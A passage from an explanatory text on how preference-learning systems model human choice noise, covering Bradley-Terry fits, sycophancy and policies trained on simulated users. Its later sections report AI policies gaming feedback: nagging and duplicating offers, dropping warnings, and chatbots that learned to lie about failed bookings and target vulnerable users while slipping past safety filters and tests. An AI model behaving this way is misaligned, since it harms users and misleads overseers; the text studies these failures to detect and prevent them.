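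A developer can check for this by fitting the reward model to different subsets of pairs and comparing the scores. In the example with constant slips, about 55 independent answers on each of the three pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

When error rates vary between pairs for reasons other than the utility gap, even the inferred order of preferences can be wrong. In an example from Xing, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), A over C 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), and B over C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2.0). In every pair, they choose the more valuable option most of the time. But if all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B a score of 1.11 and C a score of 0, so it ranks B first.

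This happens because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. For example, B and C could be two versions of the same short answer, one with an obvious mistake, while A is a long answer that readers find hard to compare with either. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write B, even though most people choose A over B.

We can test for this kind of misfit by adding up the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons. For any set of Bradley-Terry scores, the sum must be zero because the score differences cancel. It is also zero if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because attention then only rescales the scores. In Xing's example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

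Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so no single set of scores fully explains the votes.

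However, the misfit was tiny. The best set of scores fit the votes only 0.0034 bits per vote worse than the observed win rates did, and Xing estimates that more than half of this gap is noise. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the evidence for cycles weakened (p = 0.06). Bradley-Terry scores therefore seem to be a good summary of which models win most often. The result is weaker evidence about reward models, which score individual answers, because each pair in the Arena analysis averages over many prompts and voters, and averaging could hide or create cycles.

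A good fit also doesn't show that the scores measure what people care about. If people prefer familiar formats to the same degree in every comparison, that preference becomes part of each score. The cycles still add up to zero, and nothing in the fit reveals the preference.

A developer can even get a perfect fit without asking anyone for a preference. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources. Suppose a developer takes the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected answers from a weak one. If 30% of the strong model's answers and 10% of the weak model's contain a list, and the answers differ in no other way, the fitted score is 1.35 higher for answers with a list. That difference reflects only how often each model writes lists, since no one judged whether lists are better.

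### Headcounts that look like strength

A learner makes a similar mistake when it pools answers from different people. If 88 of 100 people always choose short answers and 12 always choose long ones, the pooled log-odds are 2.0. A softmax learner infers that short answers are much better for a typical user. But the 88 may hardly care, while the 12 may need the detail to do their jobs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward learning as a hidden social welfare function, meaning that it weighs people's preferences against each other using weights nobody chose.

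Pooling also loses information about who the people are. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Suppose half the people in one group rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, while in a second group half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. But everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would need to know which group they have.

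In this example, keeping each person's answers together would be enough. People in the first group who choose A over B also choose B over C, and in the other group they choose C over B. The answers of a softmax user that represents the whole population don't show this pattern, because it draws fresh noise for every answer.

### Averaging answers

Because a softmax user's answers are independent, repeating a question can show which option the user prefers even when the options have similar utilities. At a utility gap of 0.2, each answer is right 55% of the time, and the majority of about 270 answers is right 95% of the time.

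Now suppose a person gets 55% of close questions right because they misjudge the other 45% the same way each time. Their average accuracy matches the softmax user's, but asking them the same question 270 times gives no more information than asking once. The majority answer is still right on 55% of close questions.

Real people are probably somewhere in between, and even a weak dependence between answers makes additional answers much less useful. If the correlation between a person's answers to the same question is 0.1, then 270 answers are worth about as much as ten independent ones, and collecting more can't raise this above ten. The majority of these answers is right only about 62% of the time. Asking more people helps if their errors are unrelated, but not if most of them miss the same flaw or respond to the same wording.

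Low attention increases the number of answers needed to settle close questions, even when the answers are independent. Xing proves that this number grows with the inverse square of the product of the gap and the attention multiplier. With full attention and a gap of 2, the majority of three answers is right about 96% of the time. If the attention multiplier drops to a tenth, the answers are indistinguishable from those for a gap of 0.2, and the developer again needs about 270. Giving the annotators more time or pointing out where the two options differ would usually cost less than collecting that many answers.

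A developer can check whether averaging works by including questions with known answers in a repeat-question test. If the majority answer stops getting more accurate after a few repeats, averaging helps less with real people than with simulated softmax users.

### A bias that unlimited data doesn't remove

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze one systematic error, sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, so neither sampling noise nor limited model capacity can explain a bad result.

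For each prompt containing a false belief, the analysis compares the average score of answers that agree with the user to the average score of answers that correct the user. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one, averaged over pairs, are positive. More data makes the learned scores more precise but doesn't remove a bias toward agreement. Agreement still gets the higher average score if the choices don't quite fit the model, as long as the bias toward it is large compared with the misfit.

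Because the average is over log-odds rather than votes, the result can depend heavily on a few lopsided comparisons. Suppose annotators see only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. In nine of every ten pairs, agreement gets 60% of the votes, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that it gets 99%. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections higher on average, although agreement won 54% of all votes.

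If the same annotators accidentally press the wrong key on 10% of answers, agreement's share falls from 60% to 58% in the ordinary pairs and rises from 1% to 11% in the lopsided one. The average becomes +0.08, so the reward model now favors agreement. The random slips favored neither answer, but they reversed the bias because a softmax learner treats the difference between 99% and 89% as a large difference in utility. A developer can add a small flip rate to a simulated user to see whether a result depends on such lopsided pairs.

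Shapira and colleagues also measured the tilt in public reward models. They added a user's mistake to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They didn't trace these scores back to annotators' choices, so the experiment shows that the tilt is common but doesn't show that biased annotators caused it.

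### When assuming softmax is worse than not learning

To measure more generally how much a wrong noise model harms inference, Chan and colleagues simulated people with several kinds of bias, including myopia, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their control over chance events. The simulated people moved through random environments with ten states and two actions, and the learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions each one had.

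Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 possible rewards has a log loss of 4.16. One that ends up assigning the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, which is worse than if it had observed nothing.

Learners that knew the exact bias did well. For every bias except one modeled on prospect theory, people with some level of the bias were easier to learn from than fully rational people. Biased behavior can reveal more about what people want, as a driving simulation shows. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed. Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly, and merged normally if they valued it less.

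Learners that assumed softmax noise with β = 10 did much worse, and with some biases they did worse than not learning at all. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one farther away. A softmax learner assumes the person knows about both and infers that the nearby reward is almost as large.

The learner then becomes more confident with every step, because it treats each one as independent evidence. If each of 30 steps multiplies the odds of a wrong reward over the true one by 1.5, the combined factor is about 190,000. This is the averaging problem again, with the steps of one demonstration in place of repeated answers.

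The choice of β probably caused part of the damage. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, and a learner with a lower β would have been less confident in its wrong conclusions. Log loss also grows without limit as errors become more confident, whereas a robot that acts on a slightly wrong reward may still behave well. The result is a good reason to distrust a softmax learner's confidence, but it doesn't show that the learner's best guess is usually useless.

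Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than softmax learners, and so did learners that confused one kind of short-sightedness with another. However, all the people in these experiments were simulated. A developer working with real people would first have to find out which biases they have.

### How small does the error in the noise model have to be?

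Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove one result for and one against the claim that a nearly right noise model gives a nearly right reward.

Their Theorem 2 is the pessimistic one. It applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues make them unusually fond of tiny ranges around the recorded actions. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly changes, but all the learner's data comes from inside them. (The theorem puts the squared error above half its largest possible value. The proof supports only a quarter, because an estimate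 in the middle of the range is never more than half the range away from the truth.)

Such a person would almost never produce those recordings, because their behavior rarely falls within the ranges. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that covers every person and every dataset.

Theorem 3 gives a guarantee on average, in the form of an upper bound:

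$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

The KL divergence measures how much the person's real behavior differs from the assumed model at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters to curve downward everywhere. The minimum amount of curvature is c.

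The reasoning is simplest with unlimited data. No model predicts a person's choices better than their own choice probabilities do. So the learner can improve its fit by at most the divergence at the true reward when it moves from there to a wrong one. If the curve bends sharply, the learner can't move far before the fit gets worse again.

The bound is tighter when c is larger. Suppose a softmax learner with β = 1 infers the gap between two options, and the divergence is 0.01. If the gap is at most 1, c is 0.20 and the typical error is at most 0.32. If the gap can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound on the error rises to 1.7. The bound is weakest for large gaps because people rarely choose the worse option there, so each such choice has a large effect on the inferred gap.

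The assumption can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. The curve then has two peaks, and a small change in behavior can move the best fit from one to the other.

Their formulas for specific biases can be too loose to use. One formula covers people who discount later rewards more than the learner assumes. In their grid world, it allows a divergence of around 1,000 when a person keeps 95% of a reward's value per step and the learner assumes 98%, but the squared error there can't exceed 9 anyway. The experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence for each simulated bias they tried.

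Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The people often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to the side. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and used it in place of a human player. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its noise model started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation network. The error in the inferred position shrank as the noise model came closer to the imitation network.

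This is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because pooling ten players removes the differences between them, and the network may have missed individual players' habits. The learner's model also improved by moving straight toward the correct answer. A developer who adds recency weighting or refits β can't do that, and might improve the overall match while making the inferred reward worse.

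The two sets of experiments are consistent. Hong and colleagues show that small errors in the noise model usually have small effects, and Chan and colleagues show that large ones can be disastrous. To find out which case applies, a developer can give people known rewards, as in fitting β, and measure how far their behavior is from the model's predictions. The developer should also check the inferred rewards, because Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of severely myopic people showed that a close match in behavior is not enough.

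### What choices alone can't settle

Even with unlimited data, a person's true reward is generally not the only one that best explains their behavior, although Hong and colleagues assume it is. For example, a softmax user with utilities u and rationality parameter β has the same choice probabilities as one with utilities −u and parameter −β, who tends to choose what they want least. No choice could contradict this second explanation, so we reject it only because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want.

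Allowing for attention and defaults makes the problem worse. Xing proves that any utilities can explain any set of choice probabilities if each pair can have its own default. Without defaults, the utilities only have to rank the options in the right order. For the person who slips on 10% of answers, A's utility could exceed B's by 1 or by 100. An attention multiplier of 2.2 in the first case fits the answers as well as a multiplier of 0.022 in the second. Using a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

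Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that looking for the simplest explanation of people's choices is not enough to infer their preferences. The developer also has to assume something about how people choose, or collect data other than choices. Softmax with a known β is one such assumption, and it makes the problem solvable by treating every error rate as a measure of how strong the preference is.

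### Using response times

People tend to take longer over close decisions, so response time can help show whether a gap is small. Xing examined data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known on every trial. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

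A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Telling apart four equally common gap sizes takes 2 bits, so even in the best case a learner would need more than fifty response times for the same pair.

The same data show why choices alone are a poor measure of preference strength. The effective β varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70 per unit of gap. A learner that used the pooled value of 1.14 for everyone would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.4 for the noisiest person and 2.4 for the most accurate.

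The experimenters also tracked where people looked. When the true gap was the same, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. A softmax learner would treat that increase as a difference in quality.

It is less clear how well response times would work for AI outputs. Judging two bars takes a second or two, and everything relevant is in view. Reading two essays takes minutes, mostly because of their length, so a developer would at least have to correct for length and each person's reading speed. The developer would also have to compare repeated questions separately, because people answer them faster.

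Flaws that annotators don't notice are a harder problem. Xing recommends using response times to distinguish near-ties from large gaps that people fail to resolve. That should work if people notice the difficulty and slow down. But an annotator who misses a false claim may quickly choose the more fluent answer, and the short response time would make this mistaken preference look strong. A developer could test this by planting errors of known seriousness in some answers and checking whether people who miss them respond more slowly than people comparing equally good answers.

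## Checking what a policy has learned to do to the simulated user

Unlike a learner that only infers preferences from the user's choices, a policy rewarded for those choices can influence them. A shopping assistant, for example, decides how to word an offer, which products to show next to it and how often to ask again. Training reinforces whatever increases the reward, including tricks that work only because of how the designer modeled the simulated user's noise.

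The risk is greatest when the reward is the user's response itself, such as a click, a purchase or a high rating. Developers often use such rewards because a deployed system can observe clicks but not utilities. If a softmax user accepts a bad offer by mistake, the policy still gets its reward, so it benefits from the user's errors.

### Repetition: asking until the user says yes

Suppose accepting an offer is worth 2 points less to a simulated user than refusing it. With β = 1, the user accepts 12% of the time. Because the user draws fresh noise for every question, the chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.88<sup>10</sup>, or 28%. A policy that asks up to ten times and stops at the first yes therefore succeeds 72% of the time. The user loses 0.24 points on average if the policy asks once, and 1.44 points if it asks up to ten times.

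A small penalty for each question may not stop the policy from asking repeatedly. A softmax user's choice doesn't depend on earlier questions, so the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If asking once raises the expected reward despite the penalty, so does asking again after each refusal, and the best policy is to keep asking until the user agrees.

How well nagging works depends on something that a single question can't reveal. All the users in this table accept 12% of first offers.

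| How the user answers repeated offers | Accepts at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Fresh noise every time (softmax) | 72% |
| Acceptance rates vary between users, correlation between answers 0.1 | 58% |
| Acceptance rates vary between users, correlation between answers 0.5 | 30% |
| The chance of acceptance halves after each refusal | 22% |
| The user decides once and sticks to it | 12% |

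(The second and third rows assume that acceptance rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for modeling proportions.)

A learner that averages repeated answers uses all of them, while a nagging policy discards the refusals and keeps the one acceptance. The effect on people could be worse than in the last row, since someone who has refused nine times may close the app. The designer has to add that possibility to the simulation, because the softmax formula alone doesn't make a simulated user leave.

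If users differ in β, the policy can also learn which users to nag. A user with β = 0.5 accepts the same bad offer 27% of the time, and one with β = 2 only 2% of the time. If each question carries a penalty of a tenth of the reward for an acceptance, the best policy keeps asking the noisy user and never asks the accurate one. A developer who looked only at the accurate users would miss the nagging.

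### Duplication: filling the menu with copies

A softmax user with β = 1 who values A one point more than B picks A 73% of the time. If the policy lists B five times, the probability of picking A falls to 2.72/(2.72 + 5), or 35%, because each copy of B gets its own noise and so has a separate chance to score higher than A. Economists call this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. Suppose someone is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue. This shouldn't make the person less likely to drive, but the softmax rule lowers the probability of driving from a half to a third.

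Rewarding the policy for the user's true utility doesn't remove this artifact. The policy would then list A five times, which raises A's share to 93%. In the simulation this looks like helping the user avoid mistakes, but a person would probably just see the same product five times.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a text version in which a system guesses someone's favorite pet and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". They replace the softmax user with a population in which half the people love dogs and half love cats, and the cat lovers choose at random between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" then keeps its 50% share when "feline" is added. A mixture of users can therefore handle duplicate options, although it can't produce a decoy effect.

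Copies also mislead a reward model that assumes softmax choices. Xu and colleagues compared short answers from GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4 to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They tested queries with one answer from each model and queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. In both setups, a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher in the first setup, but scored GPT-3.5's higher in the second.

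This can happen because the people who prefer GPT-4 split their votes. If 70% prefer its style and choose at random among its three answers, each of those answers gets 23% of the votes, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. In this simple version, the GPT-3.5 answer ranks first whenever the majority preferring GPT-4 is below 75%. A policy trained on the resulting scores would learn to write in the style most people like less. Xu and colleagues note that the problem is not pronounced in the most common setup, where a reward model learns from pairs of answers.

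### Blindness: what the user can't react to

The softmax user has the opposite problem with wording. In the disease problem, most people chose the safe program when its description mentioned lives saved, but not when it mentioned deaths. A softmax user with utilities attached to outcomes would choose it equally often under both descriptions. A policy that tries both descriptions gets the same average reward from each, so training neither encourages nor discourages either one.

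Harm that works through framing therefore can't appear in the results. If a developer trains an assistant on softmax users and finds no manipulative wording, that isn't evidence of whether the assistant's wording would manipulate people. The wording comes mainly from the starting model. If the developer later continues training on real clicks, wording begins to affect the reward, and the policy may start using wording to raise it.

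The simulated user's blindness to some content can also bias the policy. Suppose the developer subtracts a little reward for each word to keep answers short. A warning about side effects then lowers the reward and never changes a softmax user's choice, so the policy learns to leave it out. It also learns to leave out explanations, sources and anything else that the user doesn't read.

A simulation can also fail to reveal lying. If an assistant falsely claims to have booked a flight, a simulated user whose utilities depend on real outcomes responds as if they knew the booking had failed. The lie earns no reward, so the simulation makes the assistant look safer than it may be with people who can't check its claims. To study deception, the designer has to separate what happened from what the user believes happened.

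A developer can find these gaps before training by listing everything the policy controls and everything that enters the user's choice formula. The simulation can't test anything that is only on the first list, such as tone, order, timing or false claims.

### Recommenders that optimize menus for a softmax user

Recommender systems provide the clearest early examples of policies that shape a menu for a softmax user. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) at Google introduced RecSim, a platform for simulating users of recommender systems. Researchers could vary the users' preferences, how those preferences changed over time, and the rule they used to choose. The developers wanted to isolate particular phenomena and develop algorithms for them, and Google Research's *RecSim* announcement says that reproducing all of user behavior in detail was "not an explicit goal".

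Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, used such a simulator to develop SlateQ, a method for choosing menus that keep users engaged over a whole session. A recommender can't try every possible menu, so SlateQ estimates the long-term value Q<sub>i</sub> of the user consuming each item i. It then calculates the value of a menu as

$$\sum_{i} P(i \mid \text{menu}) \, Q_i$$

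This works if the user picks at most one item and what happens next depends only on that item. With softmax probabilities, a standard optimization method called linear programming can find the best menu exactly. The softmax rule is then part of both the recommender and the simulated user.

In one of the paper's small examples, a menu of duplicates scores higher than a varied one. The user can choose nothing, which has strength 1 and value 0. Item a has strength 2 and value 0.8, and two identical items b each have strength 1 and value 1. A menu with a and one b is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.65, while a menu with both copies of b is worth 2/3. Ie and colleagues use this example to show that quick methods can miss the best menu. But if the user treats the copies as a single item, the menu with both copies is worth only 0.5, and the quick methods' menu of a and one b is better.

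The main simulation allowed both exploits. Each document had one of 20 topics, and users chose by topic because they couldn't see a document's quality in advance. Two documents on the same topic were therefore interchangeable to users. The recommender built each menu of three from ten candidates, and if all topics were equally common, 93% of the ten-candidate sets would contain a repeated topic.

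Refusing a menu also used little of the user's time. A user started with 200 units of time, and consuming a document used 4 units, adjusted for its quality. Refusing a menu used only 0.5, so a user could refuse 400 in a row before leaving. A policy could keep showing high-quality documents that the user mostly refused and rely on occasional random clicks. Ie and colleagues don't report whether any policy did this, or whether repeated topics contributed to the gains.

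They did test the recommender on users with a different choice rule. These cascade users read from the top, paid 35% less attention to each successive position, and stopped at the first document they selected. The recommender still assumed softmax choices in training and when building menus. The table shows how much each version increased engagement compared with random menus.

| Recommender | Softmax users | Cascade users |
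|---|---|---|
| Short-term value, highest-scoring items | 4.46% | 2.31% |
| Long-term value, highest-scoring items | 6.16% | 4.75% |
| Long-term value, exact best menu for a softmax user | 9.67% | 4.82% |

Long-term planning still beat the short-term version, so Ie and colleagues conclude that SlateQ is relatively robust. But the benefit of calculating the exact best menu fell from 3.5 percentage points to less than 0.1. One likely reason is that the exact method ignores the order of the menu, because order doesn't affect a softmax user.

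They also suggest that Q-learning exploited the incorrect choice model more than SARSA, a learning method that evaluates the menus it has actually shown. The evidence is weak. Comparable versions of the two methods tied at 5.78% with softmax users, and SARSA led only 4.32% to 4.13% with cascade users. The recommender also seems to have learned from the cascade users' clicks, while incorrectly modeling them as softmax choices. Training it on softmax users and then switching to cascade users would have been a harder test.

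SlateQ also had a three-week live test, in which a small share of YouTube users received recommendations from a SARSA version of it. They spent significantly more time engaged than users of the existing short-term system. This version learned from logs of real people, not from softmax users in a simulator. It chose the highest-scoring items instead of the exact best menu, and ordered them by score because people scroll from the top. So the test supports estimating long-term value item by item, but doesn't show that a policy trained on simulated softmax users works on people. The test also measured engagement, which may not be what users want.

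### Recommender simulators since 2019

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls RecSim's models of users and items too simple and argues that, without enough data, it is hard to know how simulated users and items should be distributed. Google released a redesigned version, RecSim NG, in 2021. Mladenov and Hsu (2021) write in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* that closing the gap between simulation and real-world use had become increasingly important.

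Simulated users can also be useful without being very realistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) uses them to test how a recommender responds to different patterns of behavior, and cautions against assuming that this requires very realistic users. For example, a simple user who always clicks on one topic can show whether a recommender narrows its menus in response. Because this tests the recommender, the result depends less on how people choose.

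More recent simulators often use a prompted or trained language model to write the user's answers. In *AlignUSER* (2026) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), the simulated user reads a page of titles and short descriptions, and can click on an item to see a longer description. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which bases its simulated user on psychology, includes a platform that records which items the user saw and clicked. Users that read text can react to wording, which the softmax user ignores by design, but a policy can then exploit whatever text the language model responds to.

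### Language models trained on simulated feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users that were language models rather than softmax choosers. The experiments show that policies can exploit simulated feedback, but they aren't evidence about the softmax rule.

A language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The experimenters treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They used four kinds of conversation:

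- In therapy-talk, users described problems such as addiction or anger and wanted support for harmful behavior.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip a medication, and reported a good experience if they did it.
- In political-questions, users hinted at their own views and asked for the chatbot's opinion.

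The chatbot started as a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which behaved well apart from some lapses in action-advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down the risks of harmful actions, and agreeing with extreme political views.

Only one part of the setup resembles the softmax rule. In action-advice, GPT-4o-mini rated how likely the user was to take the harmful action on a five-point scale. A logistic function, which is the softmax formula for two options, then turned the average rating into a probability. If the ratings ran from 1 to 5 and entered the formula unscaled, the user would take the action at least 73% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. The input was still a language model's judgment rather than a utility set by the designer.

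### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which Williams and colleagues consider unrealistic for therapy-talk. For that setting, they therefore made most users reward good advice and only a vulnerable minority reward encouragement of harmful behavior. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on its advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

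The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even without the word "gullible" in their profiles. In one version, half of the users were vulnerable, and the only clue in the profile was a favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had with the original profiles. In two harder versions, it had to rely on subtle differences in the users' messages or on how they replied. There, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

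These results don't show how many people would reward such replies, because the experimenters prompted the simulated users to do so. Some details are also artificial, such as the booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues argue that the findings matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such feedback, since 2% was enough. That seems reasonable for targeting, provided the real system can recognize those users and receives enough feedback from them to learn.

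### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it didn't reduce the harmful behavior by much. It did improve the chatbot's score on a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better. The score was 0.14 before training, 0.06 after therapy-talk training with safety data, and 0.13 after training with 2% vulnerable users and no safety data. A developer relying on this test would have concluded that the first kind of training had made the chatbot safer and the second had made no difference.

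They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general prompt, a list of principles, and a finer scale for harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but no version worked best in every environment. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the behavior from borderline ones that passed. In booking-assistance, the filter could stop the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then discouraged users from booking at all. For example, it told one user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring.

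Filtering a softmax simulation can fail in a similar way. If a developer forbids a policy from repeating a question word for word, the policy can rephrase it, and the simulated user will still draw fresh noise. If the developer removes exact duplicates from menus, near-copies with the same utility will work just as well. Fixing the user model so that these tricks no longer work is better.

### Signs that a policy is exploiting the simulator

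A developer can look for exploits by keeping the trained policy fixed and changing the simulated user, so that any change in reward comes from the user. These checks use only the simulation, so they can't reveal harm that the simulated user can't detect.

1. Compare the reward with the user's utility. In the repetition example, moving from one attempt to ten raises acceptances from 12% to 72% while the user's average loss grows sixfold. If reward rises as utility falls, the policy is profiting from errors.

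2. Raise β. With β = 3 instead of 1, ten attempts to sell the bad offer succeed only 2% of the time. An offer worth 2 points more than refusing does better than before, with acceptance on the first attempt rising from 88% to 99.8%. A gain that vanishes when users become more accurate probably came from their mistakes. Lowering β is less informative, because a user who chooses almost at random hardly distinguishes good offers from bad ones.

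3. Make errors persist. Draw the noise once for each user and each distinct option, and reuse it when the policy repeats a question or lists a copy. The first choice from any menu without copies has the same probabilities as before, so a lower reward must come from repetition or duplication. In the earlier examples, acceptance after ten attempts falls from 72% to 12%, and A's share against five copies of B returns from 35% to 73%.

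4. Change the menu size. Merge options that a person would regard as the same, then shorten the menu further. If the policy does well with ten entries but loses its advantage when they shrink to three distinct choices, the number of entries mattered more than what they offered.

5. Look at groups of users separately. Sort users by β, profile and number of attempts, and read conversations from the groups where the reward rose most. An average over all users could easily hide behavior aimed at 2% of them.

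6. Have someone read the highest-reward sessions without seeing the scores. The reader should mark anything that they wouldn't expect to work on a person, such as asking the same question ten times, offering five copies of one product or dropping every warning. If these sessions still earn high rewards, the developer should find out which assumption about the user makes the behavior pay.

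## Varying or replacing the simulated user

When a policy exploits a quirk of the simulated user, the developer has to change the simulation and train again. The usual options are to make the answers noisier, train on a mixture of user types, fit a model to recorded human behavior, or generate the answers with a language model. Developers often combine them.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it misses | Main cost |
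|---|---|---|---|
| More noise | A user who is more consistent than people | Errors that recur in the same direction | Each answer carries less information |
| Mixture of user types | Lasting disagreement between people | Types that the designer didn't think of | The designer must choose the types and their shares |
| Model fitted to behavior | Habits specific to the task | Situations that never came up in the recordings | Human data for each task |
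| Language-model user | No reaction to wording, no real conversation | The right strength of those reactions | Nobody sets the noise model, so someone has to measure it |

### AlpacaFarm: thirteen annotators and a coin

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test of added noise in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted to compare methods for training chatbots on pairwise feedback without paying crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons each time. Their models are now old. The chatbot was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the best simulated annotators ran on GPT-4. But they trained chatbots with the same methods on both simulated and human labels, so we can see where the simulation matched people and where it didn't.

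Their simplest annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% compared with 66%), but it was far too consistent. One label differed from the majority of three other labels for the same pair 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for GPT-4.

They made two changes. First, they replaced the single annotator with 13, built on three OpenAI models with different prompts. Two of the 13 had instructions to prefer long or short answers. This raised the rate to 26%. Then they replaced a random half of the labels with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of all labels, and the rate rose to 43%. (A coin toss needs no annotator, so this also halved the cost, to $6 per 1,000 comparisons.)

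The noise affected over-optimization, in which raising a reward model's score past some point makes the outputs worse by the true standard. Dubois and colleagues increased the amount of optimization in several methods, for example by running more steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or by generating more answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the resulting answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

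The win rate rose and then fell with both the human labels and the 13 noisy annotators. With the single GPT-4 annotator it kept rising, so a researcher who used only that simulator would have seen no need to stop. With that simulator, the best of 1,024 answers also came out well ahead of PPO, but with human labels PPO was ahead, by 55% to 51%.

Most of this effect came from the random flips. When the experimenters kept the 13 annotators but left out the flips, the win rate kept rising, so a mixture of annotators was not enough by itself to cause over-optimization. When they added flips to the single GPT-4 annotator, over-optimization seemed to appear there too.

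It is less clear that flips explain over-optimization with people. The experimenters tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect. This made the simulated annotators noisier than the human ones. If every pair were equally hard, a flip rate of about 12% would have matched people's 35%, and even 17.5% produced no over-optimization, so something else about human labels probably contributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found over-optimization with a simulated annotator that always chose the better answer, so it doesn't require noisy labels.

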